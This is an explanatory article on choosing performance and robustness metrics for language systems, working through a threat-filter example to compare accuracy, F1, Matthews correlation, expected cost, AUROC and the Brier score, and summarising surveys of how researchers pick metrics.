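# Choosing metrics for the performance and robustness of language systems, and why no single metric suits every use

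## What performance and robustness metrics measure, and why there are so many

A metric for a language system is a rule that turns the system's outputs on a test into a number. Examples are the share of exam questions that a chatbot answers correctly and the share of spam that a mail filter lets through. Researchers use metrics to compare systems, developers use them to decide when a system is ready for release, and buyers often have little other information. Performance metrics measure how well a system does its task on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Robustness metrics measure how well that performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, or when someone changes them to cause errors.

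A metric is one part of a test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models, and distinguishes the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the stored one. If a model reasons correctly but writes "twelve" where the answer key has "12", a strict matching program marks it wrong, so the score depends on formatting as well as reasoning.

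A metric is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing attacks against AI systems, borrows a four-level scheme from the social sciences to show where validity can fail. For a filter meant to catch threatening messages, the first level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a threat. The second is the systematized concept, a written definition that settles whether "you'll regret this" or a joke between friends counts. The third is the instrument, here the human labelling and the scoring rule, and the fourth is the measurements of individual messages. If the definition leaves out veiled threats, no change to the scoring formula can correct the omission.

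The kind of metric that can be used depends on what the system produces. A system that assigns labels picks from a fixed set (threat or harmless, positive or negative, answer A to D), so it can be scored by counting how many labels are correct. A system that writes text has no such set. Two good translations of a sentence may share hardly any words, so the scorer needs a stand-in for quality, such as closeness to a human-written text or a rating from a trained model or a person. Computer code and answers to maths problems are also text, but a program can run the code or check the answer. For that reason, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) left such tasks out of their survey of text generation, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*

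### Robustness as correctness on changed data

The usual definition of robustness starts from an ordinary test and swaps the data. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the system, which has learned from pairs $(x, y)$ drawn from some source $\mathcal{D}$. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, take test pairs $(x', y')$ from a different source $\mathcal{D}'$ and measure

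$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\mathcal{D}'}\,[\,f(x')=y'\,].$$

The bracket is 1 when the system answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}'$. Testers never have all of $\mathcal{D}'$, so they estimate this average from a sample. If they add typos to 1,000 messages and the filter labels 910 of them correctly, the estimate is 0.91. The original messages are called clean inputs, and the versions with typos are called perturbed inputs.

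A system's scores on clean text and on attacked text can differ greatly. The survey *Robust Natural Language Processing* (Omar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on a system that used BERT, a widely used language model at the time, to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The system was right 90.3% of the time on clean text and 45.8% of the time after an attack that changed a single well-chosen character.

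This robustness formula is ordinary accuracy computed on other data, so it has the same flaws as accuracy. The result can't be interpreted without knowing what $\mathcal{D}'$ is, and there are three common ways to build it.

Some robustness metrics measure how a system handles deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for an alteration that makes it fail, such as misspelling the one word that reveals a threat. Others measure how it handles ordinary variation, such as harmless typos, missing punctuation and different phrasings of the same request. A third group tests the system on new data, which nobody has altered but which comes from a different source, as when a filter built on forum posts has to read teenagers' text messages. Wang and colleagues sort the research more coarsely, into synthetic and naturally occurring changes. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra,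 2025) sorts it more finely and treats typing noise and reworded prompts separately.

The distinction matters because success against one kind of change is poor evidence of success against another. Wang and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which robustness to synthetic changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and they note that few studies had examined the question for language. The formula also fits attacks poorly, because an average suggests random draws, while an attacker tries many alterations of a message and keeps the one that works. The attacker in effect chooses $\mathcal{D}'$, which gets harder as the attacker tries more alterations.

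Most testers assume that a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, so $y' = y$. Wang and colleagues report that when another team checked several existing methods of altering text, a significant portion of the altered examples either had a different correct label or left human raters disagreeing about it. A program that swaps synonyms might turn "I'm going to hit you" into "I'm going to reach you". A filter that lets the new message through is right, but the test counts it as an error. Other researchers change the label on purpose, turning "I will hurt you" into "I would never hurt you", and a robust system should then change its answer too. A system that keeps its first answer does well on the usual kind of test and badly on this one.

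This definition of robustness works even less well for systems that write text, because there is no single $y'$ to match. Measuring their robustness first requires a trustworthy way to compare two open-ended texts, and Wang and colleagues name the lack of one as a major challenge.

### Why the literature holds so many metrics

Omar and colleagues went through the research on robust language systems and reviewed six metrics that it used.

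| Metric | What it measures | Drawback that the survey gives |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that cause a failure, as a share of all attempts | Leaves out the quality of the altered inputs |
| Error rate | How often the system misclassifies an input | Leaves out differences between the inputs it gets wrong |
| IBP bounds tightness | How narrow the proven limits on the system's output are when words may change | Needs ordinary accuracy and training accuracy beside it |
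| Classification accuracy | How often the system classifies correctly under various attacks | Leaves out the quality of individual examples |
| Diversity | How distinct the training examples of different classes are | Has no clear link to precision and recall, two standard scores for classifiers |
| Fairness | Whether the data represent people fairly and the results are free of prejudice | Too coarse to tell one unintended bias from another |

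IBP stands for interval bound propagation, a method that computes limits which no permitted change to the input can push the output past.

The survey gives two reasons for the variety. Some metrics have shortcomings that keep them out of many applications, so researchers need others, and some have advocates because they are simple and easy to interpret. The first reason fits bounds tightness well, since that metric suits someone who wants a proof about word substitutions but is of little use to someone worried about paraphrase. It explains less about attack success rate, error rate and accuracy. The survey gives all three much the same drawback, which is that they count examples without regard to what the examples are like, so switching between them doesn't avoid the problem. Error rate is also just one minus accuracy when both use the same inputs, so reporting both adds no information. Simplicity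 is probably the better explanation for why these three are so common.

"Diversity" and "fairness" are more concerns than defined measurements, and the survey gives no formula for either. It treats diversity as a property of the training data, but its example is a training method by Zhu and colleagues that raised one model's overall test score from 78.3% to 79.4% and another's from 88.5% to 88.8%. Those scores measure task performance rather than the diversity of the data. For fairness, the survey cites an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against female applicants after training on too few women's résumés. This example shows why a fairness metric would be useful, but not how to compute one. Kumar and Mishra come closer to a metric when they describe comparing a defined rate, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, across demographic groups.

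Their 2025 survey also suggests that metrics vary because robustness covers so much, not only because of defects. They define robustness as a model's ability to maintain consistent performance, reliability and intended behaviour, including accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, however its inputs, contexts or data change. Almost any failure of a language model fits that definition. Their table of metrics has seven categories, including loss of performance, consistency, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and hallucination. They conclude that "no single metric tells the whole story", which is hard to dispute given such a broad definition.

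Part of the variety comes from naming. In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) found 812 different metric names in the July 2020 contents of Papers with Code, an open repository of machine-learning results. After they merged synonyms, abbreviations and sub-variants by hand, 187 distinct metrics remained, and they could not assign a metric to 271 entries. The 187 metrics cover all of machine learning, including image recognition and game playing.

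Language processing showed little variety in its metrics. BLEU, which scores a text by the short runs of words it shares with a human-written reference, appeared on 300 of 491 benchmark datasets, or 61.1%. ROUGE, a similar family of scores for summaries, came second with 23.2%. In 80.2% of cases, BLEU was used with no other metric. These figures cover only metrics specific to language, not general ones such as accuracy. Papers often left out which variant they had used. "ROUGE-1" can mean a precision score, a recall score or a combination of the two, so a reader who sees only the name cannot tell whether two papers' figures are comparable.

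Those figures are now dated, since the data stop before the spread of chatbots. Reiter (2026) reports in *NLG Evaluation* that none of the 25 papers at a 1990 conference on text generation contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010 reviewers expected BLEU in papers on translation and ROUGE in papers on summaries. As systems improved, a machine's text could be better than the human reference, so closeness to the reference was no longer a sensible goal. Researchers turned to metrics for factual accuracy and omissions, and to LLM judges, which are large language models that grade another system's output. The old metrics stayed in use.

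*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from 2023 and found 283 metric names, which it grouped into 38 families. The papers introduced 76 new metrics but named and proposed only eight of them for future use. They gave no reason for the choice in 76.9% of all metric uses, and in another 10.3% the reason was that earlier work had used the same metric. BLEU was still the most common family, and 63.6% of the papers that used it gave no implementation details, although different implementations produce incompatible scores.

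Yang and colleagues did a much larger survey, using language models to extract the data and people to check samples of it. Of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, about 95% used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%. Yang and colleagues use the term "metric inertia" for the habit of keeping BLEU and ROUGE and adding newer scores next to them. They also read 50 papers closely to check whether each stated which quality its metrics were supposed to measure. Only 6% did so for every metric. One paper used BLEU to measure coherence, another to measure retention of content, and a third to measure relevance. These findings suggest that the survey by Omar and colleagues was a little generous to the field. If most authors give no reason for choosing a metric, then weighing shortcomings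 explains only some of the variety, and custom explains a good deal of the rest.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) counts the metrics used in papers on binary classifiers, systems that assign one of two labels. Accuracy appeared in about 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. No other metric reached a quarter. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) surveyed recent shared tasks, competitions in which many teams submit systems for the same problem, and found that the organisers often had no convincing argument for their metric. The resulting ranking can look arbitrary, since another metric might have ordered the systems differently. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match for at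 least part of the score, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A filter for threatening messages

Suppose a messaging service tests three threat filters on the same 1,000 messages, of which 50 are threats and 950 are harmless. Filter A catches 25 of the threats and raises 5 false alarms. Filter B catches 45 and raises 55 false alarms. Filter C flags nothing.

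A confusion matrix is a table that sets the true class of each input against the system's decision. Here are the three matrices side by side:

| True class | A: flagged | A: let through | B: flagged | B: let through | C: flagged | C: let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (50) | 25 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Harmless (950) | 5 | 945 | 55 | 895 | 0 | 950 |

Every common metric for this kind of system reduces four of these counts to one number. Nobody would buy filter C, but it is a useful check, because a metric that ranks it highly does not reflect the filter's purpose. Either A or B could be the better choice, depending on facts about the service that the table does not include. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, likewise starts with defining an evaluation's objectives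 and covers running it later.

Different kinds of error do different harm. A missed threat may leave someone in danger, while a false alarm may block an innocent message or waste a moderator's time. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) opens with a factory manager who must choose between two classifiers for electronic components. Most of the usual metrics favour the second. When the manager asks how anyone knows that they are appropriate, the developers answer that the metrics are widely used. The manager is right to ask, because the better choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The first classifier makes one kind of mistake on 15% of components and the opposite kind on 23%, while the second makes them on 18% and 7%. The second makes far fewer mistakes in total, but if a mistake of the first kind costs more than about 5.3 times as much as one of the second kind,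 the first classifier's mistakes cost less overall.

The choice of robustness test depends partly on whether people are likely to try to fool the system. People who send threats have a motive to get past a threat filter, and they can try again after each failure. Few people have such a motive with a system that sorts customer letters by topic, so its owner will learn more from a test with ordinary typos than from one with misspellings chosen to cause errors.

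The right test also depends on who writes the input. A company that always sends a model the same carefully written instruction can test that one instruction, but a system used by the public has to be tested on what the public types. Reiter describes an experiment on health questions, by Andrew Bean and another group of colleagues, in which language models did well when they received the medical scenario directly and when a second model played the patient. The results were much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

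It also matters whether a person checks the output. If moderators read everything the filter flags, they have to read 100 messages with B and 30 with A, so B's extra false alarms take up working time. If the service deletes flagged messages automatically, using B means deleting 55 harmless messages in every thousand, and nobody reviews the deletions.

The last question is whether rare failures matter more than the average. Reiter describes a medical system whose output is good 99.9% of the time and harmful 0.1% of the time, and calls this unacceptable, although 99.9% would be an excellent leaderboard score. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones. An ordinary test may also miss the problem, because 1,000 randomly chosen test cases have about a 37% chance of producing no harmful output.

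## Scoring a system that assigns labels

### Putting a price on mistakes

One way to choose between the three threat filters is to compare the total harm their mistakes do. Suppose that a missed threat does as much harm as $c$ false alarms, and that correct decisions do no harm. Filter A misses 25 threats and raises 5 false alarms, so its mistakes do as much harm as $25c + 5$ false alarms. The total is $5c + 55$ for filter B and $50c$ for filter C, which flags nothing. B does less harm than A when $5c + 55 < 25c + 5$, that is, when $c > 2.5$.

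The service needs only a rough value of $c$. If its managers agree that missing a threat is at least ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, B is better than A, whether the true figure is 10 or 50. B remains the least harmful choice until $c$ reaches 179, when flagging every message becomes better. Filter C is the least harmful only if $c$ is below 0.2, which means that one false alarm does more harm than five missed threats.

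Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the general version of this calculation, called the expected cost:

$$EC=\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}\,P_i\,R_{ij}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $i$, $R_{ij}$ is the share of that class for which the system makes decision $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of making that decision for that class. Testers can replace the class shares in their test with the shares they expect in real use, without collecting new data. The set of decisions can also differ from the set of classes. A doctor reading a brain scan has two classes, tumour and no tumour, but can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. A threat filter could likewise have a third decision, to ask a moderator.

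A raw cost is hard to interpret, so Ferrer divides it by the cost of the best system that ignores its inputs. For a threat filter, that system flags either nothing or everything, whichever has the lower cost. At $c = 10$, flagging nothing costs 500, A costs 255 and B costs 105, so the normalised costs are 0.51 for A and 0.21 for B. At $c = 1$, B's normalised cost is 60/50, or 1.2. A value above 1 means the service would do better without the filter.

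Even correct decisions can have a cost. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a measure for card fraud that includes the cost of investigating every flagged transaction, whether or not it is fraud. The messaging service is in the same position if moderators read every flagged message. If missing a threat is as bad as having to read $c$ messages, the total loss, measured in readings, is $25c + 30$ for A and $5c + 100$ for B, so B is better only when $c$ exceeds 3.5.

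### What the common metrics assume

Most published comparisons leave costs out and use a standard metric. The metrics below are all calculated from the four counts in the confusion matrix. TP (true positives) is the number of threats the filter flags, FN (false negatives) is the number of threats it misses, FP (false positives) is the number of harmless messages it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless messages it lets through. The total is $n$.

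| Metric | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{TP+TN}{n}$ | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 0.833 | 0.450 | undefined |
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0 |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FN+FP}$ | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$ | 0.747 | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$ | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0 |
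| Matthews correlation coefficient | $\frac{TP\times TN-FN\times FP}{\sqrt{\text{threats}\times\text{harmless}\times\text{flagged}\times\text{let through}}}$ | 0.632 | 0.612 | 0 by convention |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and ranking by accuracy is the same as ranking by cost with $c = 1$. C makes 50 mistakes and B makes 60, so the useless filter ranks above B. If a missed threat did no more harm than a false alarm, that ranking would be right, and the service would do better to switch B off. But equal costs are rare. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* points out that in criminal sentencing they would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Even so, Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which some 97% of reported results for classifiers were error rates, the complement of accuracy.

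Precision is the share of flagged messages that are threats, and recall is the share of threats that the filter flags. Neither is enough alone. For example, a filter can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. Precision also depends heavily on how common threats are. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

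F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that is low whenever either number is low. The usual advice, repeated in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that F1 is especially useful when one class is much rarer than the other. The objection to it is easiest to see from the amount by which F1 falls short of 1:

$$1-F_1=\frac{FN+FP}{(TP+FN)+(TP+FP)}$$

The numerator is the number of mistakes, with both kinds counted equally, and the denominator is the number of real threats plus the number of flagged messages. A makes 30 mistakes and flags 30 messages, so its fraction is 30/80. B makes 60 mistakes but flags 100 messages, so its fraction is 60/150, which is nearly the same. If two systems make the same number of mistakes, the one that flags more gets the higher F1. Ferrer compares three systems that each make 90 mistakes on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive.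 F1 is 0.69 if all the mistakes are false alarms, 0.55 if they are split evenly, and 0.18 if they are all misses.

Someone who cares more about misses may like that pattern, but they can't specify how much more with F1. The variant $F_\beta$ multiplies the misses by $\beta^2$. With $\beta = 2$, each miss counts as four false alarms in the top line, and the scores become 0.543 for A and 0.750 for B, which reverses the ranking. Ferrer thinks anyone willing to choose $\beta$ could choose a cost instead and so avoid the bonus for flagging more.

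Balanced accuracy is the average, across classes, of the share of each class that the system labels correctly. With 950 harmless messages and 50 threats, one missed threat lowers it as much as 19 false alarms, so using it amounts to comparing costs with $c = 19$. That value may be reasonable, but nobody chose it, since it is just the ratio of the class sizes in the test. This helps to explain a disagreement in the literature. Ferrer treats balanced accuracy as a special case of expected cost, while *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* lists it among the metrics that do not comply with decision theory, the theory of choosing actions by the value of their outcomes. Balanced accuracy ranks systems by cost on a single test, but a new test with 900 harmless messages and 100 threats would change $c$ from 19 to 9, even though a missed threat would do the same harm as before.

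Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance. Chance here means the accuracy a filter would reach on average if it flagged the same number of messages at random. A flags 30 messages and makes 30 mistakes, while flagging 30 at random would produce 77 mistakes on average. B flags 100 and makes 60 mistakes, while flagging 100 at random would produce 140. A gets the higher kappa because it makes fewer mistakes relative to random flagging, even though it misses half the threats.

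The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with threats coded as 1 and harmless messages as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* reports that people often regard it as particularly informative for unbalanced data, because it uses all four counts. Ferrer rewrites it as a product:

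$$\text{MCC}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{threats}\times\text{harmless}}{\text{flagged}\times\text{let through}}}\;\bigl(1-\text{miss rate}-\text{false alarm rate}\bigr)$$

The bracket is much larger for B (0.842) than for A (0.495). But the square root is 1.28 for A and 0.73 for B, because A flags so few messages, and this gives A the higher score. Ferrer objects that how often a system makes a decision is neither good nor bad in itself. On a test with 500 inputs of each class, a system that makes 125 mistakes of each kind scores 0.50. A system that makes 250 mistakes of one kind and none of the other scores 0.58, although both make the same total number of mistakes.

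The class mix can therefore decide which filter scores higher. Suppose that the testers had collected 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, and that each filter got the same share of each class right as before. F1 would be 0.66 for A and 0.92 for B, and the Matthews coefficient would be 0.57 for A and 0.84 for B. B would also have the higher kappa. Anyone reading such a score should check whether the share of threats in the test was close to the share the service will see.

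A small lead in F1 may also be due to chance. If A had missed two more of the 50 threats, its F1 would have been 0.590, below B's 0.600.

Because of problems like these, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for every classification task and advises against both $F_\beta$ and the Matthews coefficient.

### More than two classes

With several classes there is one more choice, which is how to combine the results for each. Suppose that a system sorts 1,000 messages into threats, insults and harmless messages:

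| True class | Called threat | Called insult | Called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (50) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Insult (150) | 5 | 105 | 40 |
| Harmless (800) | 5 | 25 | 770 |

Treating each class in turn as positive and the other two as negative gives an F1 of 0.50 for threats, 0.70 for insults and 0.95 for harmless messages. Macro averaging takes the plain mean, 0.717, so the 50 threats count as much as the 800 harmless messages. Weighted averaging weights each score by its class's share of the messages and gives 0.890. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all the classes before applying the formula and gives 0.895. Macro F1 would suit someone who worries that the system neglects rare classes, a problem the other two averages would largely hide.

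When every input gets exactly one label and every class counts, micro F1 equals accuracy. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) notes an exception in relation classification, the task of deciding how two things named in a text are related. Researchers there usually leave out the correct answers for the "no relation" class. Treating harmless messages the same way would lower the micro F1 in the example from 0.895 to 0.658. Two papers can thus report "micro F1" scores that differ by 24 points for the same output.

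"Macro F1" is also ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The first calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The second averages precision and recall over the classes, then calculates a single F1 from those averages. The formulas give 0.717 and 0.726 for the table above, but their results can differ by as much as 0.5. For example, a test set might have 999 inputs of class A and 1 of class B, and a system might label the B input and only one of the A inputs correctly. Each class then has an F1 of 0.002, so the first formula gives 0.002. Average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so the second gives about 0.5.

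Opitz quotes a team that trained its model for a 2023 shared task (a research competition) without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 differently. Only 10 of the 42 shared-task papers in Opitz's survey gave a formula for their metric.

Opitz also reanalysed a 2017 competition in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight, 66.4%. Its recall was also more even across the classes, ranging from 64.0% to 69.8%, while that of one of the winners ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. Someone who didn't know which kinds of tweet would be common could reasonably have chosen the fifth system.

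### Scores that need no threshold

Many classifiers give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Filters A and B could be the same model with a high threshold and a low one. Some metrics are meant to evaluate the model without fixing the threshold.

The most common metric that covers all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of threats caught against the share of harmless messages flagged as the threshold moves. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, defines the same area more simply, as the probability that the model gives a positive example a higher score than a negative one. Suppose three threats score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless messages score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.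 The threat has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs of a threat and a harmless message, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

If A and B are one model at two thresholds, they have the same AUROC, so it can't help the service choose between them. A model with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts. A threat filter with those rates would raise about 10 false alarms and catch fewer than 10 of the 50 threats.

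That paper therefore recommends reporting the share of positives caught at a fixed false alarm rate. This requires checking that the threshold produces the stated rate on data not used to choose it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, thresholds meant to flag 1% of human documents flagged 1.1% on one collection and 0.9% on another. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports AUROC and the share caught at a 5% false alarm rate, and adds the Matthews coefficient and balanced accuracy because one of its datasets is unbalanced. The threat filters show that the Matthews coefficient and balanced accuracy can rank systems in opposite orders, so a reader may still have to decide which one matters.

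Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve for comparing models when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that it is generally better for this purpose. They show that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive labels are more common. A threat filter chosen using this metric might improve mainly for the groups of users who already receive the most threats.

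AUROC also hides a choice about how much each kind of mistake matters. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* builds on a 2009 result by David Hand: if a model's scores are accurate probabilities, AUROC reflects the model's average loss over many thresholds, weighted according to its own scores. AUROC may therefore weigh the same mistakes differently for two models. The paper finds AUROC more suitable when decisions compete for a limited resource whose size varies. For example, moderators might read the highest-scoring messages each day but have more time on some days than others.

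For separate decisions where the relative harm of misses and false alarms is uncertain, the same paper recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If a miss counts as a loss of $1-t$, a false alarm counts as a loss of $t$, and the decision threshold is set at $t$, the Brier score is twice the average loss as $t$ varies evenly from 0 to 1. Many of those values of $t$ are unrealistic, so the paper derives a version that covers only a plausible range.

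Its example is a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Guidelines differ on whether to offer it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A threshold of 2% implies that missing a cancer is as bad as 49 unnecessary treatments. A model adjusted for the 2% threshold had a worse Brier score over all thresholds than the unadjusted model, 0.0415 against 0.0263 (lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, the adjusted model had the better score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A clinic that relied on the score over all thresholds would have rejected the model that did better at the thresholds doctors actually consider.

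### Why no metric can have every good property

One can list the properties that a good metric should have and look for a metric that has them all, instead of comparing metrics case by case. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* and proved that no metric for two classes has all the properties, because three of them cannot hold together.

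$M(X,Y)$ is the score when $X$ is the true list of labels and $Y$ is the predicted list, and $M(TP,FN,FP,TN)$ is the same score calculated from the four counts. The definitions of monotonicity and constant baseline exclude lists that put every input in the same class.

*Monotonicity* means that correcting a mistake always raises the score:

$$M(TP{+}1,FN{-}1,FP,TN)>M(TP,FN,FP,TN)$$

$$M(TP,FN,FP{-}1,TN{+}1)>M(TP,FN,FP,TN)$$

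*Distance* means that the score can be turned into a measure of how far apart two lists are. If $m$ is the score for a perfect match, then $d(X,Y)=m-M(X,Y)$ must be zero only for identical lists, must be the same in both directions, and must obey the triangle inequality

$$d(X,Z)\le d(X,Y)+d(Y,Z).$$

Because the error rate is a distance, it can put a limit on a system's real error even when the "true" labels are imperfect. If human labellers were wrong about 3% of the messages, a filter with a measured accuracy of 97% has a real accuracy of at least 94%, since its real error rate can be no more than the sum of the two 3% error rates.

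*Constant baseline* means that guessing gets the same score on average however many inputs the guesser flags. If $R_k$ is a random list with $k$ positives, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M(X,R_k)]=b\quad\text{for every }k\text{ from }1\text{ to }n-1.$$

When messages are flagged at random, accuracy depends on how many are flagged. On the 1,000 messages, flagging 30 at random gives an average accuracy of 92.3%, and flagging 100 gives 86.0%. Balanced accuracy averages 0.5 in both cases.

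The proof takes a true list $X$ with a single positive among $n$ inputs, where $n$ is at least 3. A guess with one positive matches $X$ with probability $1/n$ and scores $m$. Otherwise it has one miss and one false alarm, and its score is $u=M(0,1,1,n-2)$. A guess with two positives includes the right one with probability $2/n$ and scores $v=M(1,0,1,n-2)$. Otherwise it has one miss and two false alarms, and scores $w=M(0,1,2,n-3)$. With a constant baseline the two averages are equal, and multiplying both by $n$ gives

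$$m+(n-1)u=2v+(n-2)w.$$

Now let $Z$ be a list whose single positive is in a different place from the one in $X$, and let $Y$ be a list with both positives. The distance from $X$ to $Z$ is $m-u$. The distances from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ are both $m-v$. The triangle inequality then gives $m-u\le 2(m-v)$, or

$$2v-m\le u.$$

The baseline equation gives $2v-m=(n-1)u-(n-2)w$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $(n-2)u\le(n-2)w$, and so $u\le w$. But $w$ is the score with one more false alarm than $u$, so monotonicity requires $u>w$. The three properties therefore cannot all hold.

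The Matthews coefficient shows the conflict between keeping a constant baseline and satisfying the triangle inequality. With ten inputs, $m=1$, $u=-0.111$, $v=0.667$ and $w=-0.167$. Guessing scores exactly 0 on average with one positive or two, so the baseline is constant. But the distance from $X$ to $Z$ is 1.111 directly and only 0.667 through $Y$, which breaks the triangle inequality.

A metric that lacks the distance property can have all the others on the list, which also include symmetry between the two classes and fixed best and worst scores. Gösgens and colleagues describe a family of such metrics, which includes the Matthews coefficient and a new metric, symmetric balanced accuracy. For two classes, symmetric balanced accuracy is the average of the recall and precision of each class. It keeps these properties with more than two classes.

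A distance is possible if the baseline doesn't have to be exactly constant. The paper defines one as the angle whose cosine is the Matthews coefficient, divided by $\pi$, so a perfect match gives 0 and no correlation gives 0.5. In the ten-input example, the direct distance from $X$ to $Z$ is now 0.535, exactly the length of the route through $Y$. The baseline varies only slightly, with guessing giving an average distance of 0.482 with one positive and 0.496 with two.

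The authors reject the remaining option, giving up monotonicity, because a higher score would no longer mean a better match. Some widely used metrics, including kappa and the Matthews coefficient, lack monotonicity when there are three or more classes. In one of their examples, a system labels nine inputs, seven of which belong to the same class, and gets only one of those seven right. Its Matthews score is 0.400, but the score rises to 0.411 if the system gets that one wrong too.

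They also tested how often the choice of metric matters in practice. In a weather service run by the Russian company Yandex, they compared six versions of a rain forecast, all from one model with different thresholds, over 12 days and for periods from ten minutes to two hours ahead. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed about which of two versions was better in 96.5% of comparisons, while F1 and kappa disagreed in only 3.3%. When rain is rare, accuracy favours high thresholds and balanced accuracy favours lower ones, so these two metrics were almost bound to disagree in this test. The 96.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often they would disagree on unrelated models.

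In a more ordinary comparison, the researchers ranked seven systems that sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment. FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, came fifth by accuracy but second by macro F1, while a system using BERT came second by accuracy and fifth by macro F1. One system came first by every metric, so the choice of metric affected only the ranking below it. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with equal numbers in each class, the rankings began to differ only at fifth place, between two systems with accuracies of 86.46% and 86.43%.

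### General axioms or the problem at hand

Gösgens and colleagues use their list of properties to recommend the Matthews coefficient for general use with two classes and symmetric balanced accuracy with more. Hand and colleagues think this list is the wrong starting point. They separate structural properties, such as a fixed maximum or a constant baseline, from properties that come from the purpose of the classification, such as which mistakes are worse. They think only the second kind can show that a metric is right for a task.

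The best argument for general axioms is that many metrics have to serve people when nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does them. The organisers of a public competition can't ask every future user for a value of $c$, but they can rule out metrics that give high scores to systems with no skill. On the test with 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, slightly above filter A's 0.664. Its Matthews score is 0. People can also agree on axioms before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder for them to pick whichever metric favours their own system.

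The best argument for starting from the problem is that a property can be a fault in one task and an advantage in another. F1 leaves out true negatives, so more correct rejections don't raise it. Gösgens and colleagues count this against F1, but a search engine's designers may want it. If a library adds a million irrelevant documents and the engine returns none of them, accuracy rises towards 100% even though users see no better results, while F1 stays the same. Hand and colleagues call such features "*properties* rather than *shortcomings*".

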